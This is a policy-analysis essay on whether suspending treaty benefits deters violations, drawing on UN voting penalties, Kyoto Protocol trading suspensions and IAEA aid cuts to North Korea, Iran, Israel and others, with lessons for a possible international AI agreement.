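Downs and colleagues set the discount factor d at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 per cent. Even under permanent suspension, a state then loses only 19 times its yearly benefit, because distant losses count for little. The invented figures below apply this calculation to three possible AI agreements.

| Agreement | Benefit lost per year of suspension | One-off gain from cheating | Shortest suspension that deters |
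|---|---|---|---|
| Modest limits | 1 | 1.5 | 2 years |
| Stricter limits | 2 | 8 | 5 years |
| Very strict limits | 3 | 60 | None, since permanent exclusion costs only 57 |

Suppose governments know they would never suspend a member for more than two years. They would sign only the first agreement, because they could expect members to cheat on the other two. Everybody would then comply, and nobody would be suspended. A researcher looking at the record would find perfect compliance without punishment, and might recommend the same relaxed approach for much stricter limits, where it would fail.

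Downs and colleagues give a similar example with tariffs. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariffs again. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even permanent punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions about how much each government gains from protecting its industries, so the general pattern, that deeper cuts need longer punishment, matters more than the exact numbers.

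Punishing a violation of a trade agreement by returning to high tariffs also harms the country that imposes them. Suspending benefits under an AI agreement avoids this problem, because the other members can keep their own limits on training.

The article's historical evidence is mixed, though much of it supports its argument. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, so complying with it was easy. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. In trade, commitments did become deeper, and enforcement became stricter too. Members used authorised sanctions only once under the old trade agreement, GATT, whereas the World Trade Organization made authorisation almost automatic.

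The closest parallel to suspending a benefit is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. They then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and almost all owners installed the tanks. But inspecting a tank is also much easier than catching a ship discharging oil at night, so the penalty does not fully explain why owners complied.

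Downs and colleagues concede that a few treaties, such as the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. They suspect these cuts resulted more from the decline of the Soviet Union than from the treaties. They also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

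Each side can overstate the other's position. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes managerial scholars as thinking formal enforcement "almost irrelevant". But the Chayeses accept that some violations are deliberate, and one of their own examples supports the enforcement theory. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States stayed in the treaty and raised the matter for years, but it also made progress on future arms agreements depend on a solution. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Persuasion may have helped, but the United States was also withholding something the Soviet Union wanted.

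### What the theories predict about suspension

If the Chayeses are right, most suspended states will be poor or badly organised, because those are the states that miss deadlines. They will recover their rights once somebody helps them fix the problem, and suspension will do little to speed this up. If Downs and colleagues are right, suspension will work when the benefit is worth more to a state than the violation and the state can't get a good substitute elsewhere. States with much to gain from cheating will stay out of the agreement or leave when they face the penalty.

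The theories differ most sharply over a state that wants to comply but cannot. Suppose a member of an AI agreement must report all its large data centres, and the treaty body is training the officials who will do it. If the member misses its deadline and the treaty body suspends all its benefits, including the training, the suspension prolongs the violation. This could easily happen, because technical services are among the benefits that organisations suspend.

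This member gained nothing by its violation, so a penalty of any kind would have little to deter. That includes the penalty a supporter of the enforcement theory might propose instead, which is to stop the member's computing time and continue the training.

The treaty body may not know whether a violator is unable or unwilling to comply, since a government that is hiding a data centre has an incentive to claim a shortage of staff. An offer of foreign experts may reveal the difference, because a government that lacks staff will probably accept and one with something to hide will probably find a reason to refuse.

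### Unpaid dues at the United Nations

UN members that fall far enough behind on their dues automatically lose their vote in the General Assembly. Governments have faced this penalty many times, so it is a good test of these predictions. In January 2021 ten members owed enough to lose their votes. The Assembly let Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia keep voting because it accepted that they could not pay. The Central African Republic, the Republic of the Congo, Iran, Libya, Niger, South Sudan and Zimbabwe lost their votes. Niger could recover its vote by paying less than $10,000. By early June only Iran and the Central African Republic still had no vote.

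Debts as small as Niger's are more likely to come from slow paperwork or a shortage of cash than from defiance, as the Chayeses would expect. Still, Niger had received bills for years, and it paid the missing amount only after the penalty took effect.

Iran lost its vote mostly because it could not pay, though the reason was unusual. It had to pay about $16 million to recover the vote and said that US sanctions blocked the transfer. In June 2021 the United States allowed a payment from Iranian money frozen in South Korea, and Iran could vote again. It lost the vote again in January 2022 and recovered it within weeks, when South Korea paid about $18 million from the same funds. Iran clearly valued its vote, but it could not have paid without help from two other governments.

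Venezuela lost its vote in the same month. It needed to pay about $40 million to regain it, and still had no vote in 2024. Like Iran, it was under US sanctions, and its economy had collapsed, so the case does not show whether Venezuela was unable to pay or thought the vote wasn't worth the money.

The penalty has worked less well against powerful members. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping operations that they considered unlawful. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote, and the United States insisted that the penalty be applied. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly did almost all its business that session without voting. In August 1965 the United States dropped its demand and reserved the right to withhold its own payments in future.

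The United States nearly lost its vote in the UN General Assembly in 1999, when it owed more than $1 billion. Congress approved $926 million in stages, on condition that the UN made reforms, and a payment in December saved the vote. The threat of losing the vote helped to secure the money, but the United States was also the largest debtor, and a year later the Assembly reduced its share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent.

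The rule also limits debts without clearing them, because a member recovers its vote by paying just enough to get back under the limit, and many governments pay no more than that. Georgia, Moldova and Tajikistan did clear old debts, but under multi-year payment plans, which are closer to what the Chayeses recommend.

### Emissions trading under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell the unused part to another. Countries could trade only if they kept reliable records of their emissions. The treaty's compliance committee had one branch that advised countries in difficulty and another that imposed penalties, including suspension from trading. Six countries were suspended between 2008 and 2011.

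| Country | Suspended | Restored | Length | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 months | Its record-keeping system was disrupted when the work moved to another institution |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 | 26 months | It claimed a larger emissions allowance than the rules gave it |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 months | Weak record-keeping system |
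| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 | 11 months | Weak record-keeping system |
| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 months | Weak record-keeping system |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 months | Weak record-keeping system |

All six corrected the problem and none left the treaty. The five with weak or disrupted systems submitted plans, reorganised the work and let outside experts check the results. Croatia argued that an earlier decision under the parent climate treaty entitled it to the extra allowance. It appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2011 and accepted the lower figure.

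The Chayeses could point out that incapacity explains five of the cases and a disputed rule explains the sixth. But expert reviewers had already told the governments what was wrong and given them a chance to correct it before the penalty branch became involved. After the suspension, the governments made the corrections that restored their rights. This suggests that the penalty had an effect beyond that of the advice, although six cases without a comparison group cannot prove it.

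There were also good reasons for this penalty to work. Industry in Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had shrunk after communism ended, so these countries had large unused allowances to sell and lost possible income while suspended. Improving their records cost far less. The suspension also took away nothing they needed to make those improvements, so it avoided the problem of withdrawing help from a state that needs it.

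Canada did not, however, keep the treaty's main promise. It had agreed to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, and would lose the right to sell allowances. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended, and it never faced the penalty. The penalty was weak in any case, because it depended on the violator accepting a target for the next period. As Downs and colleagues would have expected, a modest penalty was enough to enforce record-keeping, which costs little, but no available penalty could enforce the expensive emissions cuts.

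### Evidence from later research

Later research mostly supports using help and penalties together. In the European Union, governments break rules both because the rules are burdensome and because they lack administrative capacity. The record in trade, environmental and human rights agreements suggests that compliance is best where treaty bodies can respond to both problems. However, a statistical test on the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe and North America, found little support for the Chayeses' explanations. The obligations were clear, members had enough time, and members with greater political capacity did not comply better.

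The Montreal Protocol shows one way to combine penalties with help. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The other members supported international funding for Russia on the condition that it report its data and restrict its exports. Donors paid out the money as Russia made progress, so the help was also the benefit they could withhold. Russia used the money to close its production at the end of 2000.

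Evidence on what suspension achieves by itself is less encouraging. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that it has no effect on a country's domestic political institutions. Coercion can also make matters worse, according to research on governments already seeking nuclear weapons. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics compares the policies these governments faced between 1945 and 2012, including sanctions, military threats, aid and cooperation agreements. She counts any step away from a weapon as success, and also checks whether the weapons programme sped up after each policy, which most earlier studies did not do.

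Petrovics finds that lasting commitments to cooperate were the most effective at persuading governments to cut back their nuclear programmes, while coercive policies carried the greatest risk of speeding them up. She argues that governments also infer other countries' intentions from the policies they adopt. Sanctions penalize a government for seeking a bomb, but they also make the outside world seem hostile, which is a reason to want one. Cooperation offers a reward and makes the world look safer. She adds that some inducements fail and some coercive policies carry little risk.

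There are two reasons for caution in applying this to benefit suspension. Governments may save coercion for the most determined opponents, who would have continued anyway, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The study also covers only states that had already started, so it leaves out those that never began because they feared the penalty. Petrovics cites earlier work suggesting that sanctions do deter such states. This is the selection problem again, but here it makes penalties look less useful than they are.

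Her result also points to a difficulty in designing an AI agreement. Cooperation worked best when governments expected it to last. If a treaty body can withdraw a benefit at short notice, it has a better penalty, but governments have less assurance that the benefit will last. A government that fears being cut off has a reason to build its own models while it still has access to everyone else's.

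## What did cutting nuclear technical aid achieve?

Since 1981 the IAEA has cut technical aid to Israel, Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Israel never accepted the inspections that the other members demanded, North Korea left the agency three days after losing its aid, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Iraq's weapons programme ended after a lost war and years of intrusive inspections, so the aid cut can have contributed little. The aid was small in every case for which figures exist, and that explains much of why cutting it had so little effect.

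### What the programme delivers

Most projects in the IAEA's technical cooperation programme use radiation and radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming or water supply, for example to treat cancer, breed better crops or control tsetse flies. Few involve power stations.

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives detailed figures. In 2007 the programme paid out just over $93 million to 122 countries and territories, an average of about $760,000 each. Some 1,290 projects were running in mid-2008, so a typical project cost roughly $70,000 a year. Projects typically lasted three to four years. About 1,600 people a year received fellowships to study abroad. Iran received $15.6 million between 1997 and 2007, or about $1.4 million a year, nearly twice the average.

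Members pay for the programme through a voluntary fund, and each has a target share. The United States provided about a quarter of the programme's budget in 2007. That year 62 members paid less than their share, including 47 that paid nothing, and members in arrears could still receive aid. The programme has not grown dramatically. It had $63.3 million in 1996, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* by Fischer, a senior official there for more than twenty years. According to a news summary by AllMind, the agency proposed 452 projects for 2026 and 2027, and by the end of October 2025 its members had paid €70.6 million into the fund, 72.1 per cent of the target.

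A government usually submits its ideas more than a year before a project begins. The agency's staff screen them, and a committee of the Board of Governors considers the proposals before the 35-member Board approves them, normally in November. The Board can refuse a new request by leaving it off the list of projects for approval. But because one approval covers the whole life of a project, stopping a running project requires a new decision against a named member. The programme's guiding principles also rule out political, economic or military conditions that are inconsistent with the agency's Statute.

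### North Korea leaves

North Korea let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in under a safeguards agreement in 1992, and they soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. North Korea refused and then announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it suspended its departure in June after talks with the United States.

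The dispute became a crisis over a small reactor at Yongbyon. By measuring its fuel rods, inspectors could learn how long the rods had been inside, and therefore whether North Korea had secretly removed earlier fuel and extracted plutonium from it. They wanted to set aside selected rods to measure later. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting them do so, and by early June it was too late to select the rods. The agency judged this loss irreversible, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994).

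On 10 June 1994 the IAEA Board suspended all aid to North Korea except medical aid, using the clause in its Statute on breaches of safeguards. Whitaker (1994) reported in *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea* that diplomats thought it significant that China did not vote in North Korea's favour. North Korea immediately said it would no longer guarantee the continuity of inspections, and on 13 June it left the agency. Its foreign minister gave the "sanctions" as the reason in a note reproduced in the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994). He complained of an attack on his country's sovereign rights and dignity, and did not mention any aid project it would miss.

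North Korea still had to accept inspections after it left the agency, because its safeguards agreement under the NPT required them and the agency considered that agreement still in force. Taiwan was a partial precedent. In 1972, after the UN had recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative, the agency ended all technical cooperation with Taiwan but continued to inspect its nuclear plants.

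In practice, North Korea decided how much the inspectors could see. They were able to stay after former US President Jimmy Carter met Kim Il Sung in mid-June. In July, North Korea kept them out of two fuel facilities and cited its withdrawal from the agency as one reason for limiting their work. In September, it offered them wider access, which it credited to progress in talks with Washington.

Those talks led to an agreement in October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for regular deliveries of fuel oil and a promise of two large power reactors, expected to cost more than $4 billion. By comparison, the agency's technical cooperation budget for all its members was about $63 million in 1995. The wider sanctions that Western governments were considering also threatened far more money than the agency's aid, because they could have blocked the money sent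 home by Koreans living in Japan, which Whitaker put at between $400 million and $1 billion a year.

The plutonium freeze lasted until 2002. That year the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. It had carried out six tests by September 2017, and it has not rejoined the agency.

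The threat of losing aid did not deter North Korea from destroying the evidence, although the clause allowing the cut had been in the Statute since 1957. By the time the Board acted, no pressure could have recovered that evidence. The cut also gave North Korea a pretext for restricting inspections, although it had been obstructing them for more than a year and might well have continued anyway. The cut probably didn't deprive the weapons programme of any help, because the plutonium came from North Korea's own reactor and reprocessing plant, and nothing in the agency's account links either facility to the agency's aid.

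### Iran stays and carries on

Inspectors discovered in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about two decades. In November 2006 Iran asked the agency for help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak, which it said would make medical isotopes. Boureston and Lacey, in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, expected the reactor to produce about nine kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The Board declined to help, through a compromise that the press described as shelving the request. At the same meeting it approved other new Iranian projects. Lewis (2007) counted six of these in *What's One TC Project Among Friends?*

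On 23 December 2006 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions because Iran had not stopped enriching uranium. The resolution limited the agency's technical cooperation with Iran to food, farming, medicine, safety or other humanitarian purposes, and to light-water reactors such as the one Russia was building at Bushehr. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, including through other organisations they belong to. The Board therefore had a legal ground outside the agency's Statute for cutting aid, and did not have to find that Iran deserved the penalty. An AI treaty body could use the same route only if none of the Council's five permanent members vetoed it.

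The agency's staff then reviewed all 55 projects in which Iran took part or was entitled to take part. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) gives the results.

| Type of project | May continue | Case-by-case screening | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 11 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Regional | 20 | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| Interregional | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
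| All | 33 | 12 | 10 | 55 |

The three national projects on the stopped list concerned planning for future nuclear power stations, setting up a nuclear technology centre, and using radiation to treat cables and make heat-shrinkable materials. The four regional ones dealt with management and planning. Projects that continued included cancer medicines, tests for foot-and-mouth disease, a study of groundwater around Tehran and safety advice for Bushehr. For projects with mixed purposes, staff would screen each activity when Iran asked for it. While the Board considered the list, the staff held back three fellowships, one place on a training course and fifteen purchases or shipments.

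The Board had approved two of the three stopped national projects, the power planning and the technology centre, only four months earlier. Nothing in the staff's review suggests that they had learned anything new about these two projects. But the Security Council had since acted, and the new rule allowed projects only for certain purposes. None of the three projects, including the work on cables, had a permitted purpose.

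The Board approved the cuts by consensus on 8 March 2007, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). Headlines such as UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* made the penalty sound larger than it was. Twelve of the 22 projects could still deliver whatever passed the screening, and only four were Iran's own national projects. During the discussions, Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and other countries complained of political interference in a programme that many developing states regard as their right. Developing countries on the Board accepted the cuts because the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had recommended them.

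Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, replied that "none of these projects are related to the enrichment program" and that enrichment would continue as planned. The list of projects largely supports him. Boureston and Lacey argue that one interregional project, a forum on designing and operating reactors, could have built up expertise useful for forbidden work, but they do not claim that it contributed directly.

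The cost to Iran was also very low. Downs and colleagues value a permanent loss at 19 times the yearly benefit. By that measure, permanently losing all of its $1.4 million a year in aid would have cost Iran about $27 million. Russia's contract for Bushehr alone was worth about $1 billion, and the resolution did not affect it.

Iran's enrichment record shows no sign that the aid mattered.

| Period | Agency aid | Enrichment |
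|---|---|---|
| March 2007 to January 2016 | Resolution 1737 limits it | Iran goes from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 installed in 2013 and enriches to nearly 20 per cent from 2010; it scales back from 2014 under an interim deal |
| January 2016 to September 2025 | No Security Council limit | Iran stays at or below 3.67 per cent until mid-2019, then reaches 60 per cent in April 2021 |
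| Since September 2025 | The limit returns, though Iran, Russia and China reject it | Israel and the United States had bombed the main plants in June; inspectors could not verify the remaining stock in November |

Iran's largest expansion of uranium enrichment before the 2015 nuclear deal came while its aid was restricted. It came closest to weapons-grade uranium after the restriction had ended, when it enriched to 60 per cent. Bombs usually need about 90 per cent, but most of the work of enrichment is done by 60 per cent. Sanctions and the American withdrawal from the deal explain the turning points better than the aid restriction does. American and European sanctions from 2012 cut Iran's oil exports by about half, and relief from them was Iran's main gain from the deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits it set the following year.

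The 2015 deal removed the restriction on aid as part of a much larger exchange. The Security Council's earlier resolutions lapsed in January 2016, after Iran had dismantled centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and disabled the core of the Arak reactor. The deal encouraged civil nuclear cooperation with Iran, including through the agency's programme, and the other parties promised to help redesign Arak so that it would produce much less plutonium. The Board's refusal to help with this reactor in 2006 had not stopped its construction. The offer to help redesign it, together with sanctions relief, did more to reduce the danger than the refusal had.

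In August 2025 France, Germany and Britain used a procedure in the deal to bring back the old UN sanctions, and the limits in Resolution 1737 returned with them on 28 September. In the three governments' view, the agency may again help Iran only for the permitted purposes. Iran, Russia and China say the procedure was invalid, and Russia and China have seats on the Board that applies the limits. The restored resolution has no expiry date, so the Council would have to vote to end it.

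By then inspection was a more urgent problem than aid. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the June attacks had not damaged. AllMind reported that they still had no access to the damaged ones and could not determine how much enriched uranium Iran had left. The agency last estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent on the day the attacks began.

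The cuts therefore did not deter Iran, which is unsurprising given how little it lost. Their effect on the weapons-related work is harder to judge. Refusing help for Arak was reasonable because the reactor could make plutonium, but the help concerned safety, and refusing it did not stop construction. The cuts of March 2007 may have kept some planning skills and contacts from Iran's nuclear officials, but they did not affect the enrichment programme, which had never depended on the agency. Boureston and Lacey hope that losing aid might deter other states from breaking the rules. That is possible, but the Iranian case is not evidence for it.

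### Israel, South Africa and Iraq

Cutting aid to Israel, the smallest of the cuts, caused the IAEA the most trouble. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad that France had built for Iraq and that was under the agency's safeguards. That September the agency's General Conference voted 51 to 8, with 27 abstentions, to suspend all technical assistance to Israel. The aid had been worth about $145,000 in 1980, according to the State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981). The same resolution gave Israel a year to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, after which the members would consider suspending its rights.

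Iraq had wanted Israel expelled. Other Arab and developing states proposed suspending Israel's membership rights, which required a two-thirds majority. The United States warned that it would leave the conference and reassess its role in the agency if the suspension passed. Weeks of lobbying persuaded enough governments, many of them in Latin America, to block the proposal. The United States would accept Israel losing aid, but not a precedent that might be used to suspend Israel from the UN General Assembly.

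In 1982 Israel's opponents challenged its credentials instead, which needed only a simple majority. According to Fischer, the vote was tied until the delegate of Madagascar said that he had been present and wanted his vote counted. The conference's president accepted this, and the challenge succeeded by one vote. The American and British delegations walked out, followed by most other Western ones. The United States, the largest contributor to both the agency's regular budget and its aid programme, stopped taking part in its work. But the credentials covered only that conference, which ended within about an hour, and Israel could then operate in the agency as usual. The United States came back in February 1983, after the director general had confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

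The aid took much longer to return. Restoring it was on the agenda of the IAEA's General Conference in 1994, and GAO lists Israel among the recipients of aid between 1997 and 2007. Israel has never placed all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, so it regained its aid without doing what the members had asked. The suspension failed as pressure, and $145,000 a year was far too little to matter to a well-established weapons programme. The precedent still has political uses. At the General Conference of September 2025, Iran drew attention to the attacks on its own facilities, and BASIC's *Echoes of the past* relates the terms it used to earlier strikes in the region.

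South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, but the agency never formally suspended it. In 1977 the Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, and in 1979 the General Conference rejected its delegates' credentials. From 1982 the UN General Assembly asked the agency every year not to help South Africa's nuclear programme. The government had begun building nuclear warheads by 1979, and none of these measures stopped it from building six.

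In June 1987 the Board voted 22 to 12 to recommend suspending South Africa's rights of membership. Several Western governments objected that suspension would undermine their efforts to bring South Africa into the NPT. When South Africa hinted that it might join, the General Conference postponed its decision, and did so again in later years. South Africa joined in July 1991, gave inspectors more access than its agreement required, and revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled the warheads. It regained its seat on the Board in 1995, after apartheid had ended.

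The threat of suspension may have helped, since it was pending while the government changed its nuclear policy, and members delayed suspension as long as South Africa seemed to be making progress. But the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the government was preparing to negotiate with the black majority, and any of these could have led to the same decision. The agency's measures could deny South Africa little, because it enriched uranium in its own plant, outside safeguards.

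Iraq also lost its technical aid over suspected weapons work, DW reported. It had run a secret weapons programme for several years, perhaps a decade, while it appeared to be a member in good standing. According to Fischer, the programme relied heavily on imported parts for enrichment plants, mostly from countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports. Tighter export controls would have denied Iraq more than ending its aid earlier would have. In 1981, after the Israeli attack, European governments had proposed giving Iraq extra technical assistance.

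The agency has not been consistent about whom it penalises. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Pakistan suggested the test might have consequences for technical assistance, but no governor even proposed condemning it. India was not a party to the NPT and said it had broken no agreement, but Canada disagreed. Between 1997 and 2007 the programme paid about $24.6 million to India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which had joined the treaty.

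### The American audit of 2009

To avoid helping a weapons programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to know which of its technical aid projects would be useful to one. GAO examined how well the US government and the IAEA could identify such projects, and found large gaps.

Between 1998 and 2006 the US Department of Energy and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposed projects for possible weapons risks. For 1,519 of them, or 97 per cent, the reviewers had only the title. They still found some degree of risk in 43 proposals, and the IAEA approved 34 of these. The State Department could document how it had responded in only one case. The IAEA also restricted GAO's access to the IAEA's internal reviews, so the auditors could not tell whether those worked better.

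Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, received $55.7 million in technical aid between 1997 and 2007. Neither the United States nor the agency systematically tried to limit this aid. The head of the programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" taking part. She believed the Board should decide whether to exclude a country.

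GAO asked Congress to consider withholding America's share of the money spent in such countries, as it already did for Cuba. The State Department strongly objected. Contributions go into a common fund and cannot be traced to particular projects. A donor that withholds its share therefore shrinks the fund for everyone without stopping any project in the country it wants to punish. For Iran, the American share would have been about $350,000 a year. GAO replied that the measure was a matter of principle, which largely concedes that it would have little practical effect. Only the Board, or the Security Council acting through it, could stop a project.

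The State Department also argued that no project in these countries had been shown to contribute to weapons of mass destruction. GAO answered that nobody could be confident of this, because the reviewers saw little more than project titles and some equipment and skills had both civilian and military uses. The missing information does weaken the department's assurance, but GAO found no case of such a contribution either. Researchers still disagree about whether peaceful nuclear aid makes weapons more likely.

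Fellowships are the hardest form of aid to control. The agency did not systematically check whether former fellows were still doing peaceful work at home, and a later suspension cannot take back what they have learned. Such knowledge can also spread without agency training. In the 1970s a Pakistani scientist working for a Dutch subcontractor went home with the plans for an enrichment plant and a list of companies that could supply its crucial parts.

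## Can a state claim the benefits as a right?

When the IAEA's Board cut aid projects for Iran in 2007, several developing countries objected that it had no right to withhold the aid. This is an entitlement claim, the argument that a state has a right to a benefit, so nobody may withhold it as a penalty. If the claim is sound, the suspension breaks the law. Even an unsound claim can win sympathy from other members, whose votes a treaty body needs. In nuclear matters, the claim depends on Article IV of the NPT, a treaty with 191 parties.

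### What Article IV grants

The first paragraph of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves a state free to build a reactor but does not oblige anyone to sell it one. Under that paragraph, nothing in the treaty may be interpreted as "affecting the inalienable right" of the parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. Article II forbids all other parties to make or acquire them, or to seek help in doing so.

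The second paragraph comes closer to giving states a claim on one another. All parties "undertake to facilitate, and have the right to participate in, the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Those able to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful applications, with the needs of poorer regions in mind. But the paragraph does not specify a supplier, quantity or price, and "fullest possible" leaves each government to judge what is possible. No sentence specifically entitled Iran to assistance with the Arak reactor.

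Article IV states the condition about Articles I and II only in its first paragraph, and it does not explicitly make a state's eligibility for assistance depend on that condition. Boureston and Lacey nevertheless read it as if it did. Their reading is natural because the exchange is for peaceful uses, and a state building a bomb intends a military use.

They also left out Article III, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. This gap matters because most accusations concern inspections. In 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, they agreed on principles that called for the right to be exercised in conformity with Articles I, II "as well as III". The review conferences of 2000 and 2010 used similar wording. The agenda for the 2026 conference, reprinted in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), kept the original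 reference to Articles I and II alone.

### A right that lapses, or a right that came first

On the conditional reading, a violator loses the protection of Article IV. The argument runs as follows.

1. The right covers nuclear work only if the state conforms to Articles I and II.
2. Inspections under Article III are how other states learn whether it conforms.
3. A state that hides material or facilities from inspectors has destroyed the evidence of its own conformity.
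4. Until it restores that evidence, other states need not treat its programme as protected, and may withhold help.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. A state may conform without having shown that it does, so the conclusion follows only if the accused state bears the burden of proof. Article IV does not settle who bears it.

The rival reading starts from the word "inalienable".

1. States were free to use nuclear energy before the treaty existed, and Article IV recognises this freedom without granting it.
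2. The words "in conformity with" mark the limits of the freedom, so that it does not extend to bombs. They do not create a penalty.
3. The treaty contains no clause for suspending anybody's rights.
4. A government that denies wanting a bomb therefore keeps its right unless an agreed procedure, such as those of the IAEA or the UN Security Council, restricts it.

This argument is convincing about a state's own reactors and laboratories but much weaker about aid. Before the treaty took effect in 1970, no state had a right to other countries' equipment and training, so any right to take part in the exchange comes from the treaty. The general law of treaties allows that right to be suspended after a material breach. States can also sign away freedoms they had before, as every party without nuclear weapons did when it agreed not to build them.

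The two readings lead to similar results in most of the cases so far. The IAEA Statute, which every member accepted on joining, lets the Board suspend assistance to a state that has broken its safeguards obligations. The Security Council limited aid to Iran in 2006 through a binding resolution, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter duties priority over those in other treaties. The resolution's preamble also recalled the Article IV right, including the words about conformity. So someone who holds that only agreed procedures can restrict the right would still have to accept the cut to North Korea's aid in 1994, and probably the cut to Iran's. Iran rejected the resolution as illegal, arguing that its programme was peaceful and gave the Council no ground to act.

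The readings differ more over a refusal made outside any such procedure. In November 2006 the Board declined to help with Arak, before the Council had imposed sanctions and without suspending Iran's assistance as a whole. The Board needed no special justification for this on the conditional reading, but if states have a right to take part in the exchange, Iran could at least expect a technical reason.

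### Who holds each reading

The United States, France and Germany have proposed penalties based on the conditional reading. Boureston and Lacey describe working papers that the three governments submitted to meetings of the treaty's parties. In 2004 a German and a French paper recommended withdrawing technical assistance from a state that invoked Article X, which lets a party leave on three months' notice. A US paper went further in May 2005, recommending that a state in non-compliance stop using the nuclear items it had received and either eliminate them or return them to the supplier.

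The papers addressed a gap that North Korea's withdrawal had exposed, which is that a state can collect equipment and training as a member, give notice, and keep everything. The three governments argued that the state had received these things on a condition, and that leaving the treaty ended its permission to use them. Boureston and Lacey doubt that a supplier could recover much in practice, and would rather the IAEA screened projects more strictly beforehand.

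American officials have also made a gentler argument. In a speech to an IAEA conference in November 2018, Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, called the non-proliferation regime a "critical enabler" of sharing, since suppliers share nuclear technology only when they trust that nobody will misuse it. A state could accept this claim about suppliers' willingness without agreeing that a violator forfeits a right. Ford added that the United States had given more than $374 million in extra contributions to the agency's peaceful work since 2010. Between 2011 and 2017 it provided nearly a third of the extra money for technical cooperation, more than the next eleven donors combined. He described this as a "legacy of generosity", a phrase that presents the money as a gift.

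Iran holds the other reading. At the 2026 conference, its delegate argued in a committee session that measures against proliferation must in no way restrict the inalienable right. He associated Iran with the statement of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing states. In another statement, Iran's Foreign Ministry accused a group of states of trying to "demonize" certain aspects of the right, or to "artificially link them to proliferation concerns". That sentence did not name the aspects, but enrichment is the one that has divided Iran from Western governments for two decades. The 2015 nuclear deal avoided settling the disagreement by promising that Iran would fully enjoy its right to peaceful nuclear energy "in line with its obligations", a phrase each side could interpret in its own way.

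Many non-aligned governments take a more moderate position than Iran. At a preparatory meeting in May 2007, developing countries persuaded the parties to reaffirm the right and insisted that nobody should further restrict peaceful uses for political or subjective reasons. This demand did not challenge the existing restrictions.

### The charge of political interference

The developing countries that called the programme a political tool in 2007 argued that the agency had approved Iran's projects on technical grounds, and that the Board then stopped some of them because of the Iranian government's actions elsewhere. Boureston and Lacey quote a non-aligned diplomat who warned that political interference in aid was "not something developing nations will look at positively".

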